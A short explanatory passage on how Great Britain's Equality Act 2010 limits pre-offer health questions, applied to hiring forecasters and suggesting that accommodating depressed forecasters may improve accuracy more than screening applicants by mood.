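In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally bars employers from asking about an applicant's health before offering work. Employers may still ask in some cases, for example to find out whether someone can do a task essential to the job. The rules differ elsewhere, and they may not apply in the same way to volunteers or freelance forecasters.

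An employer can still tell every applicant that the job involves updating 30 forecasts a week and ask whether they can do that. If a depressed forecaster needs flexible hours or a reminder to revisit old questions, providing these will probably improve accuracy more than selecting applicants by mood.
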